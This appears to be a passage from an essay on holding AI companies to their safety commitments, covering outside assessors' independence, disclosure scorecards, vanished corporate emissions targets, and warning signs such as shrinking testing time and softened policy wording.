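| The pilots at OpenAI | Reports already finished | Any later phase | OpenAI |
| Staff | Legal protection for those it covers | The people most likely to object | Managers, through layoffs and reassignments |

Law does best on this test, followed by the two bodies with formal power over the company. Both bodies, however, need information from inside the company, and much of it comes from people whom managers can move or dismiss. Assessors may learn a great deal, but they have no power to act on it, and the company can end their access.

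An obvious remedy is to combine them by having a trust or board committee hold the assessor's contract, for three years at a time, with money the company has paid in advance. The assessor would report to the committee, and only the committee could end the contract. A new chief executive could still be unhelpful, but could no longer get rid of the assessor by letting a pilot expire. Anthropic already has part of this arrangement, because its trustees approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports. OpenAI has a different part, because Transluce's unredacted findings go to its committee.

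### Will companies promise less?

If a regulator can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers will want the framework to contain as little as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic set out their legal duties in separate documents, which may be an early sign of this, because the separation lets a company argue that everything in its voluntary framework is optional.

A smaller promise can be worth more if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a company would either voluntarily promise safety researchers 20 units of computing power a year, with a one-in-five chance of delivering them, or accept a binding promise of 8 units, with a nine-in-ten chance. If a broken promise delivers nothing, the researchers can expect an average of 4 units from the voluntary promise and 7.2 from the binding one, which is also easier to plan around. If the binding promise were for only 4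 units, its average would fall to 3.6, and the voluntary promise would deliver more on average.

Legislators can limit how far companies shrink their commitments by listing the subjects a framework must cover, as SB 53 does. They can also bind companies to procedures rather than outcomes, because a company can more safely promise to show an assessor every skipped test than promise never to skip one.

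### Paperwork

Outside checks also produce documents, and writing them can take the place of careful work. The Nimrod safety case was wrong despite being long and expensive. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy, which limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without considering whether the report's conclusions were right.

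The danger is greater in AI than in accounting, because accountants agree on what a correct set of books looks like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough to check. An assessor's approval is then mostly one group's judgement. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can disagree with the interpretation and standards can develop.

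That is a good argument against heavy redaction, though some evidence would help competitors or criminals. It is also a reason to prefer assessors who run their own experiments over those who review documents. METR's freedom to choose what to look for in OpenAI's training run is more valuable in this respect than a longer checklist. Procedural checks are still useful because they are cheap and would catch a missing test or an unsigned waiver.

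### Assessors who need to be invited back

An assessor who publishes a harsh report may not get access next time. METR is unusually open about this pressure. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, it acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had influenced its process and how hard it fought redactions.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank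 can't dismiss its examiners.

The last point is the strongest. The point about social ties is also fair, although few people understand these models well and most of them know each other. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have relatives, partners or housemates at the company, but not those with friends there. Money seems to be less of a problem. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward, since Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

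An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that assessors can be made less dependent on the companies they assess. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change this for a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

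Rechecking an assessor's work would be harder in AI, because the chance that a model will deceive its developers is much more difficult to measure than pollution. But AI companies could copy the other two changes now, by paying into a common fund and having a regulator or an independent board assign the assessors. An assessor who wrote a harsh report about one company would then still have work the following year.

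## Judging whether a commitment is being kept

Directors, officials, journalists and employees usually lack an assessor's access to a company's records when they judge whether it is keeping its promises. Most start with what the company has published, which is sensible but often shows only whether a document exists.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. Anyone can look for a testing policy or a report on the latest model. It is harder to find out whether testers did the work, because the same sentence in a report can describe two weeks of testing or two days. The company may also test properly and still release every model on the planned date, whatever the testers find.

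Reviewers can tell whether a test result changed a decision only if they know what managers planned before seeing it. The best evidence is a release plan dated before the tests, read alongside the final decision. A reviewer with access but little time could pick one recent release, rather than let the company choose it, and follow it from the test plan to the launch.

### What a score of 83% means

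Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed scorecard of the 2023 White House commitments, covering all 16 companies that had signed. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

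Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately and gave a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. The researchers counted a company as "empowering" its trust and safety team if they found a document that identified the team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection met this test.

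The companies scored 52% on average, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 marks. Apple, which had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, came last with 13%. Protecting model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (One version of the paper gives 23% instead, because its table awards Palantir full marks while its text puts the company at zero. Three answers about one company are enough to move the average by six points.)

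A mark means that the researchers found a suitable document that the company had published by 31 December 2024. They used no leaks, press reports or outside analysis. This treats companies evenly, since each one controls what it publishes, but the score measures disclosure rather than conduct. A company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that leaves its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Still, each of the three marks for weight security went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

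High scores can also mislead. Helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that generate neither got the marks automatically. The researchers also gave credit for helpful steps that a company's other actions worked against. Meta earned the mark for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse material. OpenAI earned the mark for advancing safety research in the year it broke up its Superalignment team. This was fair, because OpenAI did publish safety research, but the mark didn't depend on whether the team had received the computing power it was promised.

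Companies' own accounts are even less reliable. Meta claimed that publishing material openly fulfilled its promise to share information with other companies and governments. Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who report flaws, but did not specify that the reward programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done to meet it. Anthropic writes the page itself, but readers can at least see where it has listed no action for a commitment.

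### Grades from a panel

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than disclosure. Seven researchers and governance specialists graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators such as testing, whistleblowing and performance on safety benchmarks. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew and decided which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

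The institute also surveyed the companies, and five answered. Some questions were about what the companies had actually done. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after the model was in broad use inside the company, so their results came too late to affect the decision to let staff use it. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card summary didn't mention them. These answers are more useful than most policy documents, but the institute can't verify them.

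The same problem affects its tracking of the Seoul commitments. Seven of the nine companies had signed, but two of those, Mistral and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), still hadn't published a framework. The institute lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. The ratings for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI match what those companies wrote in the survey. Google DeepMind had told the institute that its framework was fully implemented, but the grading sheet lists it as "in progress". A company that openly reports unfinished work can therefore look worse than one that judges its own progress more generously.

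Even checking whether a document exists can take some judgement. METR lists IBM and Samsung neither among the Seoul signatories with a framework nor among those without one. IBM has published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether they have kept the promise depends on how strictly one reads it.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Mistral objected to the index, saying its method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a reasonable complaint about the grades for safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. Axios also reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The evidence sheets are therefore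 more useful than the grades, because readers with different views can weigh the facts themselves.

The results also depend heavily on what each scorecard measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores only what companies' frameworks commit them to, and compares this with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Here are the results for four companies on all three scorecards:

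| | White House promises: public disclosures to December 2024 | Safety frameworks: written commitments in 2025 | Panel grades: evidence to 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |

Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because it contains firmer commitments to monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Meta scores lower than Google DeepMind on the other two scorecards, which cover more than the framework. A journalist could truthfully report that OpenAI scored 83% or 33%, depending on the scorecard. None of the three scorecards covers the summer of 2026, when OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach, reorganised its safety teams and paused some of its training.

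### Three hundred and twenty missing targets

Scorecards mostly cover promises that people still remember, so they can miss the ones companies quietly drop. Counting dropped promises requires a large group of promises with the same deadline, which climate policy provides. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions were due in 2020. The targets had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the firm's direct emissions or of those from the energy it bought.

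Of these firms, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8.5%) missed it. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning it and reported no result by 2021. Counting only the firms that reported a result would give a success rate of 88%.

Not all of the targets that disappeared were failures. Some firms had replaced theirs with a more ambitious one for a later year, and together the 320 firms cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. But Jiang and colleagues could use firms' own figures to check the disappeared targets that were for total emissions, and 63% of those firms would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 200 more firms missed their targets, bringing the total to roughly 290 instead of 88. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

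*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) reports that Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements when that year arrived. By then, the airline had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

Firms that missed their targets faced very few consequences. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure in their reports. The press covered three of the failures, all at firms that had admitted them. The researchers found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or environmental ratings, although firms' coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets.

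Two possible exceptions are FedEx and Kraft Heinz. Their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected, respectively, around the time that news articles reported their failures. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that firms have an unfortunate incentive not to admit failures, because the firms that got the bad publicity had admitted theirs.

AI companies can drop a goal just as quietly when they publish a new version of a framework. Outsiders can detect this by starting with a dated list of everything the company has promised and looking for the result of each promise. If they start with the company's latest report, they will see only what the company chose to keep. There are few leading AI companies, so a journalist could probably compile such lists for all of them within a few weeks. Media coverage may also help. Firms whose emissions got more coverage were less likely to let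 a target disappear, though the coverage may not have been the cause.

### Seven signs and where to look

A missing result can be seen only after the deadline, but several other records can show trouble while there is still time to act.

| Sign | Record that would show it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's post is vacant or has an interim holder | Dates of appointment and departure; job advertisements | Anyone |
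| Waivers are rising | The register of waivers and the number of releases | Directors; staff who handle waivers |
| Testers get fewer days per release | The date the final model reached them and the date they finished | Directors; testers |
| Managers refuse requests for computing power | A log of what the safety team asked for and received | Directors; the safety team |
| Reports are late | The launch date and the publication date | Anyone |
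| The wording gets softer | Dated copies of the policy, compared line by line | Anyone |
| Findings never delay or change a release | The release plan from before the tests and the final decision | Directors; senior staff |

A journalist can check three of these seven without a source inside the company. An employee may know one or two in detail and nothing about the rest. Directors can ask for all of them, and an official may be able to, depending on the law. If the company doesn't keep one of the records, it should start, because without that record nobody can tell whether the problem exists.

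xAI's framework is a good example of why old drafts are worth keeping. The draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack. The final version came out in August without them. xAI may have had a good technical reason, and a draft doesn't bind anyone, but a reader who had only the final version wouldn't know to ask.

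The last sign in the table can only be judged over many releases. Suppose that sound testing would turn up a reason to change the plan for one release in five. A company with sound testing would still go three releases without a change about half the time, and ten about 11% of the time, so three releases without a change are only weak evidence of a problem. It is much more worrying if testers reported serious problems and managers went ahead each time without changing anything. A new safeguard or a smaller launch counts as a change, so a company can take findings seriously without delaying every model.

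### One company over four quarters

An imaginary company has promised at least 15 working days of testing before each release and a safety report on launch day. Every quarter, an outside group scores the company's public documents with ten yes-or-no questions.

| | First quarter | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Head of evaluations | In post | Resigns in the last week | Interim | Interim |
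| Releases | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average testing days per release | 15 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Waivers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Requests for computing power refused | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 3 |
| Average days from launch to report | 0 | 5 | 16 | 30 |
| Promised testing time | "At least 15 working days" | Unchanged | Unchanged | "Appropriate testing" |
| Serious findings | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Findings that changed a release | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

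The disclosure score rises because the company starts rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is a real improvement. Even an honest scorer would take no marks away elsewhere, because the company still has a testing policy, a head of evaluations post and a report on every model. None of the ten questions covers how long the testing took or who holds the post.

In the second quarter there is little to worry about. One model got 13 days of testing instead of 15, someone signed a waiver for it, and the head of evaluations left. By the third quarter the average testing time has fallen to nine days, and managers are refusing half of the safety team's requests. A director should ask questions at this point, because the company still has its original promise and could return to it.

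By the fourth quarter, waivers had fallen from two to zero, but only because the new wording no longer required 15 days. Each of the four models got six days, so the company would have needed four waivers under the old wording. The number of requests that managers refused fell from four to two, but the team had almost stopped asking. Serious findings fell from four to one over the year, which could mean that the models are safer or that the testers had less time to find problems.

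Totals can mislead in the same way. The testers worked on models for 30 days in the first quarter and 24 in the fourth, but the number of releases doubled, so the average release got less than half as much testing. The company could still claim, with some justice, that it was doing nearly as much testing as before. Anyone reading the figures should therefore divide by the number of releases or requests, and keep measuring against the original promise after the company rewrites it.

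Managers might explain that automation has made testing faster. That is plausible, and the company can check it by planting ten known faults in a copy of a model. If the testers find nine of them in six days, as they used to in fifteen, the shorter schedule is probably fine. If they find only five, the testing has become less thorough as well as shorter. Until the company has run this check, a director could reasonably ask for the next model to get the full fifteen days.

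A journalist looking at the same company would see a vacancy, late reports and a change of wording. Those are reason enough to ask how many days of testing each model got and, if the company won't answer, to report that. A tester would know about the six days but perhaps not about the refused requests, so it would help to write down the dates and compare notes with colleagues before using the company's reporting channel.

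### False alarms

The departure of a company's head of safety is only weak evidence that the company is letting a safety promise slip. The person may have left for a better job or to look after a parent, and people often change jobs in a fast-growing industry, including at companies that keep their promises. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of 100 companies are letting a safety promise slip, and that the head of safety leaves in a given year at 10 of those 20 and at 24 of the other 80. Of the 34 companies that lose their head of safety, 10 are letting the promise slip, so a departure raises the chance from 20% to only about 29%.

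A large fall in testing days with no check on the results should be rarer at companies that are keeping their commitments than at those that are slipping. If 20 of 100 companies are slipping, and this happens at 12 of them and at 8 of the other 80, then a company where it happens has a 60% chance of slipping, up from 20%. The real rates are unknown, but the example shows why a sign that careful companies seldom show is more useful than one that merely looks bad.

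A restructuring is weak evidence of whether a company is keeping a safety commitment. OpenAI's preparedness work, for example, continued after the reorganisation of 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has weakened or improved its safety work unless they know who now has each duty and how much time they have for it.

Several signs may also have a single cause. In the imaginary company, the interim head might lack both the time to finish reports and the standing to win arguments over computing power. Three of the seven signs would then come from one unfilled post, and a good appointment might fix all three. Someone who treated them as separate problems would be too pessimistic about the company, though still right that it needed to act.

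Honest companies disclose more bad news. A company with a register of five waivers may be keeping its commitments better than one with no register, and Anthropic's critics know about its three-day delay because Anthropic disclosed it. Readers who treat every admission as a scandal will encourage companies to stop mentioning their targets, as a third of the firms in the emissions study did. It makes sense to judge a company more harshly for failing to report a result than for reporting a failure.

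How much evidence someone needs also depends on what they plan to do with it. A 29% chance that a promise is no longer being fully kept is enough reason for a director to ask for the testing log, which might take an afternoon to read, but not for a journalist to write that the company has broken its word.
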